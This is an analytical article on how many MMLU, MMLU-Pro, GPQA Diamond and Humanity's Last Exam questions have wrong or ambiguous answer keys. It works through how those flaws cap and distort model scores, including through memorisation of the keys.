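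Some sources of MMLU questions, including the Graduate Record Examination, use five answer options, while MMLU uses four. Whoever converted these questions had to drop one option, and in some college chemistry questions they dropped the correct one. The conversion seems to have spoiled only one of the sampled college mathematics questions.

Other questions are missing context needed to answer them. One logical fallacies question consists only of the argument that Timothy is inedible because spoiled things are inedible and Timothy is spoiled. In the source, students were asked to name the fallacy, but MMLU left out that instruction. Several business ethics questions originally listed statements and asked which were correct, but MMLU kept only the last statement. Three high school psychology questions offer options such as "I only" without the statements that the numerals refer to. The one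 flawed question in the professional medicine sample is missing the photograph that originally came with it.

Questions can also be flawed because they don't specify a place or time. The professional law questions assume US law but rarely say so, and they often don't specify a jurisdiction within the US. An answer that is correct in one place may be wrong in another, which helps explain why the most common error in the law questions is having several correct options. The professional accounting questions also assume American practice. A US foreign policy question asks how many states are likely to have nuclear weapons "right now", and new discoveries have left one astronomy question without a correct answer. The share of flawed questions in MMLU can therefore rise over time even though the questions stay the same.

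Some mistakes were already in the sources. The two equivalent formulas in formal logic came from a publisher's website, and the logical fallacies questions include a "solid slope" fallacy that appears in a set of online flashcards and almost nowhere else. In abstract algebra, some keys depend on an older definition of a ring that does not require a multiplicative identity, so a student using the modern definition can get a different answer. The human sexuality sample has 17 flawed questions, including several that ask for speculation, such as one about the sexuality of Alexander the Great.

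### How firm is 6.49%?

The sampling error leaves out disagreement over what counts as flawed. To measure this, Gema and colleagues compared the annotators' verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Adjusting for chance matters because most MMLU questions are sound, so two people who each flagged 6.5% of the questions at random would agree about 88% of the time. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the choice between error and no error, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 1.0.

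At the lower end of that range, the flaw rate depends considerably on judgement. Suppose two annotators each flag 6.5% of the questions and their kappa is 0.64. They agree on 95.6% of all questions, but both flag only 4.3%, and at least one flags 8.7%. Counting only the shared flags would give about half the flaw rate of counting every flag. The gap between these two rates is wider than the sampling interval, but it would vanish with a kappa of 1.0. The real uncertainty from judgement is therefore probably smaller than this example suggests, though it may still be comparable to the sampling error.

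The paper's authors did the annotation themselves. The limitations section says that covering MMLU's subjects properly would probably take a wider variety of experts, and that personal bias could affect the classification. Searching for original sources reduces this problem for copying mistakes, but it helps less with judging whether a legal or ethical problem has enough context.

Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. For virology, the text gives 30% wrong keys and 15% unclear questions, while the table gives 33% and 14%. For public relations, the text gives a figure above 10%, but the table gives 9%. These differences barely affect the overall estimate. The discrepancy is larger for high school macroeconomics, where the 2024 table counts 12 flawed questions, nine of them for unclear options, while the final version describes only three. A difference of nine questions out of 100 in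 that subject changes the estimate for the whole test by about a quarter of a percentage point.

Some flawed questions can still be answered. The correct answer to one professional accounting question is $241,843, but the closest option is $242,000. The experts counted this as an error, though any model that does the calculation will choose the intended option. They also flagged a high school psychology question because it relies on a racial stereotype, which is a good reason to remove it but does not necessarily make the key ambiguous. They did not count duplicates as errors, although about 20% of the college physics questions were repeats.

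Professional law is the most important borderline case. Someone who knows that the questions come from American exams can often work out which rules to apply. Models did about as well on the flawed law questions as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues see as possible evidence of memorisation, but it could also mean many of the flagged questions are answerable in practice. Only two of the 18 flagged questions have a wrong key. If all 18 counted as sound, the estimate for all of MMLU would fall from 6.49% to about 4.5%.

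## How many errors do the harder successors contain?

Harder questions are harder to check. Gema and colleagues settled many doubtful MMLU questions by finding the textbook or website they came from, which takes patience more than expertise. The questions in GPQA and HLE are new, so a checker has no original to consult and has to solve the problem, which few people can do. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks. When they scored their method, they treated every key in GPQA Diamond as correct because they thought the questions were too difficult to judge without expertise in the field.

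An expert's disagreement with the answer key is also weaker evidence of an error when the question is harder. If a geography teacher rejects the key to a high school geography question, the key is probably wrong, but a chemist who rejects the key to a question that most chemists can't answer may be the one who is mistaken. Benchmarks contain errors even in mathematics, where a proof can settle almost any dispute. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI had to correct 42% of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

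### Expert agreement on GPQA

Rein and colleagues had two specialists check each question and treated their agreement with the question's author as evidence that it has one correct answer. Before any filtering, the specialists chose the author's answer 65% of the time, so at first sight up to 35% of the questions could be flawed.

Some of those disagreements were the specialists' own mistakes. The researchers read through all the responses and found that in about a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist admitted or described an error. Counting these cases as agreement gives

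0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.7375

or about 74%, which leaves 26% in doubt. This is only a rough limit. The 26% includes sound questions on which a specialist went wrong without ever noticing, and the 74% includes flawed questions on which a specialist happened to pick the author's answer.

GPQA Diamond should have a much lower error rate. A question qualifies if both specialists chose the question writer's answer, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Many questions seem to have qualified the second way. LabIndex, an online directory of benchmarks, lists the specialists' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. It would be 100% if both specialists had answered every question correctly. If 81.3% is the average of both specialists, about 37% of the questions (74 of 198) qualified with one correct answer and one mistake.

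The remaining flaw rate depends mostly on how often specialists share an author's error. Suppose that a share ε of the original pool is flawed, that a specialist picks the author's answer with probability a on a sound question and q on a flawed one, and that the two specialists work independently. Among questions on which both agree with the author, the flawed share is

εq² / (εq² + (1 − ε)a²)

This calculation sets ε at 26% and chooses a so that overall agreement is 65%. If specialists can only guess on flawed questions, q is 0.25, a is 0.79 and the flawed share falls to 3.4%. If they share the question writer's misconception often enough to raise q to 0.5, a is 0.70 and the flawed share is 15%. The GPQA paper suggests that such coincidences are rare but does not measure them. The rate would also be higher if the calculation included the looser second route and the requirement that most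 outsiders fail the question, since a wrong key makes failure more likely.

Epoch AI's estimate falls between these two results. LabIndex reports that Epoch AI thinks about 8% of Diamond's questions (around 16) may be invalid and that at least 90% are valid.

"Invalid" can cover both serious and minor faults. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), a study of models that must answer with limited reasoning, includes a hand check of three Diamond questions. One has independent support for a different answer, one is ambiguous, and one lists the same wrong option twice, which does not affect the key. In the same study, all seven model runs sometimes agreed on an option other than the key. The paper treats this only as a reason to recheck the question, since models can share a gap in knowledge or misread a question in the same way.

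Recent scores provide another check on the 8% figure. GPT-6 Astra missed only about seven questions when Artificial Analysis tested it. If 16 questions were unanswerable, the model must have matched the answer key on at least nine of them, whereas blind guessing would have matched about four. Either fewer than 16 questions are invalid, or the model had seen some of the answers, or many of the faulty questions still point to the answer their author intended.

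The last of these certainly happens. One GPQA physics question refers to the Kraus operators of a quantum state. Kraus operators are matrices that describe a process acting on a state, such as noise, so a state doesn't have any. The second specialist pointed this out, but each question was revised only once, after the first specialist's review, and the wording stayed. The question is still answerable. The first specialist got it wrong, called that a careless mistake, and explained how to find the keyed answer by ruling out options that break basic mathematical conditions.

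### What checking costs

GPQA cost about $120,000 to build, not counting the lead researcher's salary. Its experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. Each question took very roughly half an hour to write, 15 minutes for each of two specialists to check and 20 minutes for each of three outsiders to attempt, which adds up to about two hours and $200. Three quarters of that time went into checking. More thorough work could push the cost of a similar benchmark to a million dollars or more. Experts would also be hard to recruit, because most people with deep expertise already have good jobs and don't need the extra income.

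HLE's prize pool also comes to $200 per public question, but the prizes were for writing questions. Writers received $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Reviewers did not have to verify long solutions.

HLE kept only questions that leading models failed, which made wrong answer keys a greater risk, because a model that gives the right answer fails any question with a wrong key. If only 3% of the 70,000 logged attempts had a wrong key, that would be 2,100 questions. If nearly all of them passed the filter, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers. This example overstates the numbers because it treats every attempt as a separate question. Still, any filter that selects questions models fail will concentrate errors, and only careful human checking afterwards can remove them.

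### The dispute over HLE

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, reported that 29% of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions have answers that conflict with published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse's agent Crow and independent specialists examined 321 questions. They found that the literature directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a vetted subset called HLE Bio/Chem Gold (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

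FutureHouse gave a margin of ±3.7 points, tighter than the ±5.0 that the binomial formula gives for 321 questions, but sampling error is a smaller concern than coverage. The 29% figure represents 93 of those 321 questions, which make up only 13% of HLE, so it is not a flaw rate for the whole exam.

Some of the examples are hard to defend. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer is oganesson. Laboratories have made only five atoms of it, and theory predicts that it would be solid. Another asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The listed answer is one hour, but FutureHouse and an outside expert read the US pharmacopeia as applying that limit to vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately.

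A third example is less clear. The question asks which foods researchers have recorded adult snakeflies eating, and the listed answer is nectar. FutureHouse found no such record. The question's author cited several papers and also reasoned by elimination, since three of the other foods are species with New Zealand names and no one has ever found a snakefly there. Elimination alone isn't enough, because fungus is also an option.

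HLE's organisers responded with their own figures in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Before release, they had hired students from leading American universities to solve two samples of 200 questions in full. Organisers, authors and auditors then discussed each reported error until they agreed. The organisers used the first audit to find common faults, such as open-ended questions and answers that rely on rounded numbers, and removed or revised similar questions elsewhere in the set. The second audit gave an estimated "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public questions, or about 385 of 2,500. With a sample of 200, the 95% interval is roughly 10% to 20%.

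Prompted by FutureHouse's finding, the organisers also reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. They found an error rate of about 18% after several reviewers had checked each question and its author had been able to reply. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. FutureHouse and the organisers therefore nearly agree on how often a qualified reader will object to an HLE answer in these fields, but they disagree about whether an objection proves the answer wrong.

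The organisers have a reasonable case for using several reviewers. In some disputes, one reviewer confirmed the answer using a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. The organisers also argue that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, and that some questions draw on hands-on research that never reached the literature. But an answer that no outsider can verify is a poor basis for an exam key. The 25% estimate may be too high, but 18% may be too low because question writers have an interest in defending their questions.

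The 15.4% rate is well above the error rates reported for other well-known benchmarks, although the organisers say it is in line with them. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* gave an average of 3.3% for ten popular test sets, and MMLU's rate is 6.49%.

### Re-checking all 2,500 questions

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba and its Qwen team, is the largest re-examination of HLE. Outside specialists judged the problem, the answer and the author's worked solution for each question. Several leading models also each tried the questions eight times. In-house experts made the final decision and accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions and left 689 whose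 status is uncertain.

More than 27% of HLE may be sound, because many of the 1,143 repairs changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on a model's score. The uncertain group also partly reflects the limits of the team's expertise. The repair stage covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. It left out engineering, the humanities and other fields, which make up about 22% of HLE, or 550 questions. In those fields, most questions that failed the first stage were judged "uncertain" rather than "invalid".

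The share of questions with a changed problem or answer is more useful, and the paper's accuracy results make it possible to work it out. If scores on unchanged questions stay the same, then

gain on the full set = share changed × gain on the changed questions

Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.78 points on all text-only HLE questions and 29.94 points on the changed ones. Dividing the first gain by the second implies that the team changed about 26% of the text-only questions. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the results, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. HLE has about 2,150 text-only questions, so the team changed the problem or answer in roughly 560.

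This figure also includes faults other than wrong answer keys. In computer science, 95% of the recorded faults in problem statements concerned notation, formatting or terminology. But wrong answers made up at least 70% of the faults in the answer field in every subject the team analysed, and 97% in biology and medicine. For a complete palsy of the nerve that moves the eye, one key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem, although the nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain.

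One debatable correction concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips perform the two calculations in different ways and the results differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer who had run the test could defend the original answer, which reflects the kind of practical knowledge the organisers say they wanted.

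The team also used models to find suspicious questions and draft repairs. Experts made the final decisions, and the team did not treat agreement among models as proof. The procedure could still have shifted some answer keys towards the answers models already tended to give, so 26% is best read as the share of questions that one careful team thought worth changing.

### Errors that MMLU-Pro inherited and added

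Wang and colleagues published counts of what their two rounds of expert review, first of the answers and then of the "wrong" options, turned up:

| Problem | Questions from MMLU | From the study website | From TheoremQA and SciBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 350 | 483 | 11 |
| Unusable question | 385 | 862 | 16 |
| "Wrong" option that was right | 1,953 | 293 | 20 |

Wang and colleagues started with 13,937 MMLU questions and discarded 5,886 easy ones. Of the 8,051 left, 735 (9.1%) had wrong answers or were unusable, if those two categories don't overlap. The difficulty filter probably explains why this is well above MMLU's overall error rate of 6.49%. At the overall rate, the original set would contain about 900 flawed questions, so only about 170 of the discarded ones, or 3%, would be flawed. The two reviews behind these rates used different criteria, so the comparison is rough,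 but it fits the pattern in HLE that selecting for difficulty also selects for errors.

Old errors are most likely to have survived in the law questions. All of MMLU-Pro's law questions come from MMLU, and 1,101 of the 1,140 that passed the difficulty filter are in the final set, so Wang's reviewers dropped about 39, or 3.4%. Gema and colleagues flagged 18% of their professional law sample. Wang's reviewers may have corrected some answer keys and kept the questions, but the most common fault in law was that a question had several defensible answers, which a new key doesn't fix. If 18% of the 1,140 were flawed and all 39 rejected questions were among them, about 166 flawed law questions would remain. Those alone would make up 1.4% of MMLU-Pro.

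Many of the extra options that GPT-4-Turbo wrote were correct, which was a new problem and the most frequent one in the table. The reviewers removed 2,266 such options. If they caught 95% of them, about 120 would still be in the test.

Balepur and colleagues found signs that many flawed options did get into MMLU-Pro. They had a language model check it against MMLU, and the share of questions flagged for a "wrong" option that was really correct rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. The share flagged for implausible options rose from 7% to 17%. These percentages are not believable as flaw rates. Gema's experts found several correct options in only 35 of 3,000 MMLU questions, or 1.2%, compared with the model's 10%. In tests against human judgements on writing faults, the best models reached a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5. The increase in "wrong" options that were really correct is more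 informative, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4-Turbo wrote worse options than people had. MMLU-Pro has about eight wrong options per question instead of three, so the same risk per option would raise the rate from 10% to about 26%.

In the only human measurement made after the review, Wang and colleagues had experts examine just 120 questions that GPT-4o got wrong. They attributed 2% of the failures, or about two questions, to errors in the benchmark. GPT-4o missed 27.4% of MMLU-Pro, so these errors would account for about 0.5% of the whole test. With only two cases, the true figure could be three times as high, and the method misses every flawed question on which GPT-4o happened to match the answer key. The law questions alone suggest that 0.5% is too low.

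Any errors that remain can also spread. Land and Bikel found faulty MMLU-Pro answer keys in later benchmarks whose makers had reused the questions without rechecking them.

### The published rates side by side

| Benchmark | Method of checking | Flaw rate | What counted as a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Experts checked 100 questions per subject | 6.49% | Unclear question or options, no correct option, several correct options, or a wrong key |
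| MMLU-Pro | Wang and colleagues reviewed 120 GPT-4o failures | 2% of failures, about 0.5% of the test | An error in the benchmark that caused the failure |
| MMLU-Pro | A language model judged the questions for Balepur and colleagues | 22% | A "wrong" option that seemed correct |
| GPQA, all collected questions | Two specialists answered each question | Up to about 26% | Disagreement with the author that the specialist did not put down to a mistake |
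| GPQA Diamond | Epoch AI's estimate, as given by LabIndex | About 8% | A possibly invalid question |
| HLE, text-only chemistry and biology | FutureHouse's agent and outside specialists | 29% | An answer that conflicts with published research |
| HLE, biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers, with a reply from the author | 18%, or 25% with one dissent | Expert disagreement |
| HLE, all public questions | The organisers' audit of 200 questions | 15.4% | Expert disagreement after discussion |
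| HLE, text-only | Zhai and colleagues re-checked and repaired questions | About 26% | A change to the problem or answer, including its formatting |

The rates are not directly comparable because they measure different things on different sets of questions. The experts who checked MMLU counted a badly worded question as an error even if its answer key was right, whereas FutureHouse looked for evidence against the answer. At most 26% of GPQA's questions are in doubt, and much of that figure may reflect specialists' mistakes. The 2% for MMLU-Pro covers only questions that one model failed. It also matters who did the checking, since the MMLU-Pro and HLE teams assessed their own benchmarks and FutureHouse was testing an agent it had built.

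Despite these differences, HLE almost certainly contains a larger share of flawed questions than MMLU. The lower end of the interval around the HLE organisers' own estimate is about 10%, while the upper end of the interval for MMLU is 7.5%. There is too little evidence to say whether GPQA Diamond has a smaller share than MMLU, since an estimate of 16 doubtful questions out of 198 could easily be off by half.

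## How do wrong answer keys limit the score a model can reach?

A model that knew every subject perfectly would still score below 100% on MMLU because some of the questions are flawed. Its score would depend on the share of flawed questions, which Gema and colleagues estimated at 6.49%, and on how often its answers to those questions still matched the key.

### The ceiling formula

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 65 are flawed. A model answers 95% of the 935 sound questions correctly, which earns it 888 points. On the 65 flawed questions there may be no correct answer to find, but the model still has to pick an option, and its pick matches the key 26 times. Its score is 914 out of 1,000, or 91.4%. In general,

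A = (1 − ε)a + εg

Here A is the observed accuracy, ε is the flaw rate, a is the model's accuracy on sound questions, and g is the share of flawed questions on which the model's answer matches the key. In the example, a is 95% and g is 40%.

The ceiling is the score of a model that answers every sound question correctly. Setting a to 1 gives

ceiling = 1 − ε(1 − g)

Solving the first formula for a instead gives the accuracy on sound questions that lies behind an observed score:

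a = (A − εg) / (1 − ε)

The table applies both formulas to MMLU, using an observed score of 92%, close to the best models' scores since late 2024.

| Agreement on flawed questions (g) | Ceiling on MMLU | Accuracy on sound questions if the score is 92% | Points lost to flawed questions | Share of the missing 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.5% | 98.4% | 6.5 | 81% |
| 25% | 95.1% | 96.7% | 4.9 | 61% |
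| 50% | 96.8% | 94.9% | 3.2 | 41% |

A model that scores 92% on MMLU gets between 1.6% and 5.1% of the sound questions wrong. The higher error rate is about three times the lower one, and the MMLU score alone can't narrow the range.

The uncertainty about g matters more than the sampling error in the flaw rate, ε. With g at 25%, raising ε from 5.5% to 7.5%, the ends of its 95% interval, lowers the ceiling only from 95.9% to 94.4%. Moving g from 0% to 50% changes the ceiling by more than three points.

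A g of 0% is unlikely, because o3's score of 93.3% would then mean that it answered 99.8% of the sound questions correctly, including the harder law and mathematics questions.

### Which value of g is realistic?

The value of g likely differs by type of error. The shares below come from Gema and colleagues, while the low and high values of g are rough assumptions.

| Error type | Share of MMLU | Low g | High g |
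|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 25% | 50% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 25% | 50% |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 25% | 50% |
| Several correct options | 1.54% | 50% | 70% |
| Wrong key | 1.42% | 0% | 0% |
| All flawed questions | 6.49% | 25% | 44% |

When the key is wrong, a model that chooses the right answer loses the point. A model that chooses at random matches a quarter of the wrong keys on average, so it scores higher on these questions than a model that always chooses the right answer. The effect on the whole test is small, at about 0.4 points.

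If two options are equally good, a model should match the key about half the time. The higher figure of 70% comes from professional law, where having two equally good options is the most common fault. Models in that subject matched the key about as often on flawed questions as on sound ones.

A model may still be able to answer a question that is missing information, because the options often give the answer away. Balepur and colleagues found that 49% of the MMLU questions they tested could be answered from the options alone, nearly twice the rate of blind guessing. When no option is exactly right, one may still be obviously closest, as with the accounting question whose key is off only by rounding.

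Together these assumptions put the ceiling between 95.2% and 96.4%.

Virology allows a rough check because more than half of its sampled questions are flawed. The ten models listed by Gema and colleagues scored 55% to 60% on virology overall and 86% to 93% on the sound questions. Those scores imply a g of 28% to 40%, depending on the model. The table's assumptions predict only 12% to 22%, since most of the flawed virology questions have wrong keys. The models may have memorised some of the wrong keys, or the experts may have rejected some defensible ones.

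The published scores are too inconsistent to show how wrong answer keys limit the score a model can reach. College chemistry has 100 test questions, so the experts checked all of them and found 75 without errors. GPT-4 Turbo's listed scores correspond to 53 correct answers on all 100 questions and 57 on the 75 without errors. If both scores come from the same run, this is impossible, because the 75 questions are among the 100.

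### How label errors distort comparisons

Researchers often assume that label errors affect all models equally. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested whether 12 models explain their answers faithfully, describes the noise from label errors as "constant across models" and concludes that it does not affect relative comparisons. This is true only if the models have the same g. For two models, the observed gap is

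A₁ − A₂ = (1 − ε)(a₁ − a₂) + ε(g₁ − g₂)

With equal values of g, the last term disappears and the gap merely shrinks by 6.49%, so a two-point lead on sound questions becomes 1.87 points on MMLU. With unequal values, the order can change:

| Model | Accuracy on sound questions | Agreement on flawed questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 97% | 20% | 92.0% |
| Y | 95% | 49% | 92.0% |
| Z | 95% | 60% | 92.7% |

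X is the best of these invented models at answering real questions, but it ties with Y and loses to Z.

Differences of this size do occur, at least on other kinds of test. Land and Bikel studied reward models, which score other models' answers during training, on benchmarks that involve picking the better answer. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the keys that Land and Bikel's method flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. A 40-point difference in g would move an MMLU score by 2.6 points, which is more than the gap between most leading models. A difference that large is probably an extreme case for MMLU, though, because Land and Bikel found no such pattern among reward models on factual multiple-choice questions.

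### Is a flawed test still useful?

David Rein, GPQA's first author, argues that people are too quick to dismiss a benchmark because it contains mistakes. His example is the full pool of questions collected for GPQA, up to 26% of which may be flawed. He interprets rising scores below 74% as better scientific knowledge and reasoning. Above 74%, gains may come partly from flawed questions and differences between models become harder to interpret, so the errors limit the test's usefulness only at the top of its scale. Rein worries more about whether a benchmark measures the right thing, which a correct answer key does not guarantee.

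Label errors matter little when models score far below the ceiling, as a dataset from a different field shows. *TamilEOT* (2026) describes a test of whether software can tell when a speaker on a Tamil phone call has finished talking. A check of 197 clips suggested that 97.1% of the labels were right. The best model scored 86.13%, about 11 points lower, so better labels would have done little to raise its score. The paper treats 97.1% as an estimate rather than a hard ceiling, partly because only one person had listened to the clips.

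HLE was in a similar position in April 2026, when the best models had just passed 50%. Most of its questions require an exact answer, which a model is unlikely to guess, so g should be about 5% at most if the model has not seen the questions. The organisers estimate that 15.4% of the questions are flawed, which puts the ceiling at about 85%. HLE-Verified changed 26% of the questions. Counting all of those as flawed would lower the ceiling to 75%, but some of the changes only fixed formatting.

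Rein's argument works well for large changes over time but less well for close rankings. He gets a ceiling of 74% by assuming that models never match a faulty key. If they guessed blindly on the flawed questions, the ceiling would be 80.5%. He also assumes that models learn to answer sound questions before they learn to match faulty keys. If they learn both at once, differences in how often they match faulty keys can distort scores well below the ceiling. With a flaw rate of 26%, a 20-point difference in that rate of matching changes the overall score by 5.2 points. This could account for a three-point lead at 60%, but not for a rise from 40% to 70%.

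However, Rein adds that many mistakes are predictable, such as typing errors or misconceptions that question writers share, so a good model may work out which option the writer intended. GPQA's question about Kraus operators has a wrong coefficient as well as the faulty wording, but a physicist who contacted Rein could still tell which option was intended. Above the ceiling, a higher score increasingly means that a model is better at predicting the writers' mistakes. Rein considers this a useful skill, since understanding how people go wrong matters in many fields. But it's a different skill from solving physics problems, and a leaderboard score doesn't show how much each contributed.

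### Have models memorised the wrong keys?

A model can also match a faulty key because the question and its key were in its training data. Gema and colleagues suspected this in professional law and formal logic, where models did about as well on flawed questions as on sound ones, or better. In the other error-prone subjects, models usually did worse on the flawed questions.

The types of error offer a simpler explanation. Only two of the 18 flawed law questions and one of the 13 flawed logic questions have a wrong key. In both subjects, the most common fault is that several options are correct, and the keyed option is usually one of them. In college chemistry, 21 of the 25 flawed questions have wrong keys, and models did worse on the flawed questions. MMLU's chemistry questions have been online for as long as its law questions, so widespread memorisation should have shown up in both subjects.

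The samples are also small. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 11 points for 18 questions and 13 points for 13 questions. Testing more models doesn't reduce this error much, because they all answer the same few questions.

Some models have memorised answer keys. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Sometimes a model went on to produce other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text, options and key, and none of this was in the prompt.

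| Base model | MMLU questions reproduced | GPQA questions reproduced (main set of 448) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Less than 0.1% | 0% |
| Hy3-preview | Less than 0.1% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.5% | 0% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 6.9% | 34.6% |

These are minimum figures, because a model may remember an answer without being able to reproduce the whole question. The study also recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models. The lower figure underestimates ERNIE's real ability, since it would have answered some of the leaked questions correctly without having seen them.

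Memorisation raises the ceiling directly. If a model has memorised a share m of the keys, and sound and flawed questions are equally likely to be among them, its agreement on flawed questions becomes

g′ = m + (1 − m)g

A g of 25% would rise to 51% with ERNIE's figure of 34.6% for GPQA, but only to 30% with its figure of 6.9% for MMLU, which would add about a third of a point to the MMLU ceiling.

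Leaks can also happen by accident. The developers of Soofi S, a German and English model, trained it on a dataset meant to contain paraphrases of training questions from 25 benchmarks. Shortly after release, outsiders noticed that the dataset also contained paraphrases of GPQA test questions, including some from Diamond. The developers disclosed the mistake in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) and removed GPQA from their averages for every model they compared.

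Searching for exact matches would miss many such copies. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that a screen of possible training data found paraphrased HLE questions, and others whose answers appeared as an intermediate step in a longer problem. The screen also found competition problems translated into Chinese that shared almost no wording with the originals. The paper reports removing these before training, but acknowledges that the screening could not catch everything.

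*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of how well models identify the intended meaning of an ambiguous word, describes a test for whether a model has memorised a faulty answer key. After experts correct the key, a model that memorised the old one will keep giving the old answers, so its accuracy on the corrected questions should fall. The study treats such a fall as evidence, but not proof, of memorisation. The result is harder to interpret for exam questions, because a model that predicts the question writer's mistake would also keep giving the old answer.

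### Scores above the estimated ceiling on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is the best test of whether wrong answer keys limit scores, because its top scores exceed an estimated limit. According to LabIndex, Epoch AI thinks about 8% of the questions may be invalid. If so, a model that answered every valid question correctly would score 92% if it never matched a faulty key, 94% if it matched as often as blind guessing would, and 96% if it matched half the time. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 95.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Vals AI measured 95.45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.20% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither firm developed the models, so exaggerated reporting by developers does not explain these scores.

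Luck is unlikely to be the explanation either. If 16 questions are invalid, GPT-6 Astra needed to match at least nine of their keys to reach its score, and random guessing would do that less than 1% of the time. Nine would be enough only if the model answered all of the other 182 questions correctly. If it got 98% of those right, it must have matched about 12 of the 16 faulty keys.

The simplest explanation is that fewer than 8% of the questions are invalid. If 4% were invalid, the ceiling for a model that guesses on those questions would be about 97%, and a score of 96.3% would not be surprising. Land and Bikel's results seem to support a lower rate, since their method flagged only six of the 165 Diamond questions they analysed, or 4%. Some of those six may be valid. The method looks for questions on which stronger models are less likely to match the key, which can also happen on a valid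 question when weak models guess at random and strong ones choose the same plausible wrong option.

But their method cannot detect a faulty key that strong models match. A count based on model answers therefore reflects ε(1 − g), the share of questions on which a strong model loses the point because of a flaw, rather than ε. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, so it lost at most 3.7 points to flaws. There could be few flawed questions, or more of them with keys that the model usually matches. Only specialists who check the questions themselves can determine which is the case.

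A high score can rule out an implausibly high rate of flawed questions. A language model flagged 22% of MMLU-Pro's questions as having a correct option that the answer key marks wrong. If every flag were right and models chose the keyed option on half of those questions, they could score at most 89%, but Claude Fable 5 scored 91.5%.

Predictable mistakes probably explain part of the high scores on Diamond too. Some flaws, such as the duplicated wrong option that *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* found in one question, barely hinder a model. If the 8% includes many such flaws, a strong model should match the key on far more than a quarter of those questions.

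Contamination could produce the same scores. If 8% of questions are flawed and a model guesses blindly on the flawed ones it hasn't seen, memorising as much of Diamond as ERNIE had of the main GPQA set would raise its ceiling from 94% to 96.1%. But nobody has shown that GPT-6 Astra or the Gemini models memorised that much, and three of the four base models in the leakage study reproduced no GPQA questions. An overestimated flaw rate and flaws that leave the intended answer obvious are enough to explain the scores. Memorisation may have contributed, but it is needed to explain the scores only if specialists confirm that about 16 questions have wrong keys or no way to identify the intended answer.

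Coding benchmarks show the same pattern on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, are broken. If models always failed broken tasks, no score could exceed about 70%, but NeuronFeed, a news summary site, reports pass rates of up to 80.3%. A model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some tasks are broken because their automatic tests check too little, which can make them easier to pass.

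The ceiling is the expected score of a model that knows the material and has not seen the answer key. A model can therefore exceed it by predicting the question writers' mistakes or memorising the keys. On MMLU, the best estimate of the ceiling, 95.2% to 96.4%, remains untested because o3's score of 93.3% is almost two points below the lower end. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May, and a further gain of a point or two on GPQA Diamond would be very weak evidence that a model knows more science.

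## How are label errors found, and what changes when they are removed?

Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 MMLU questions but not the other 8,342. To reduce manual work, a language model can assess each question, or a statistical test can look for unusual patterns in many models' answers, and people then check the flagged questions. Each method misses different errors, which affects how far to trust the new scores after flawed questions are removed.

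### Checking by hand

Researchers measure the other methods against expert re-checking, but experts also make mistakes. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-checked MMLU's high school mathematics questions, 100 of which are also in MMLU-Redux. The two teams agreed on 99 of them. On the other, a Redux expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. School mathematics is one of the easier subjects to check, so such mistakes are probably more common in law or virology.

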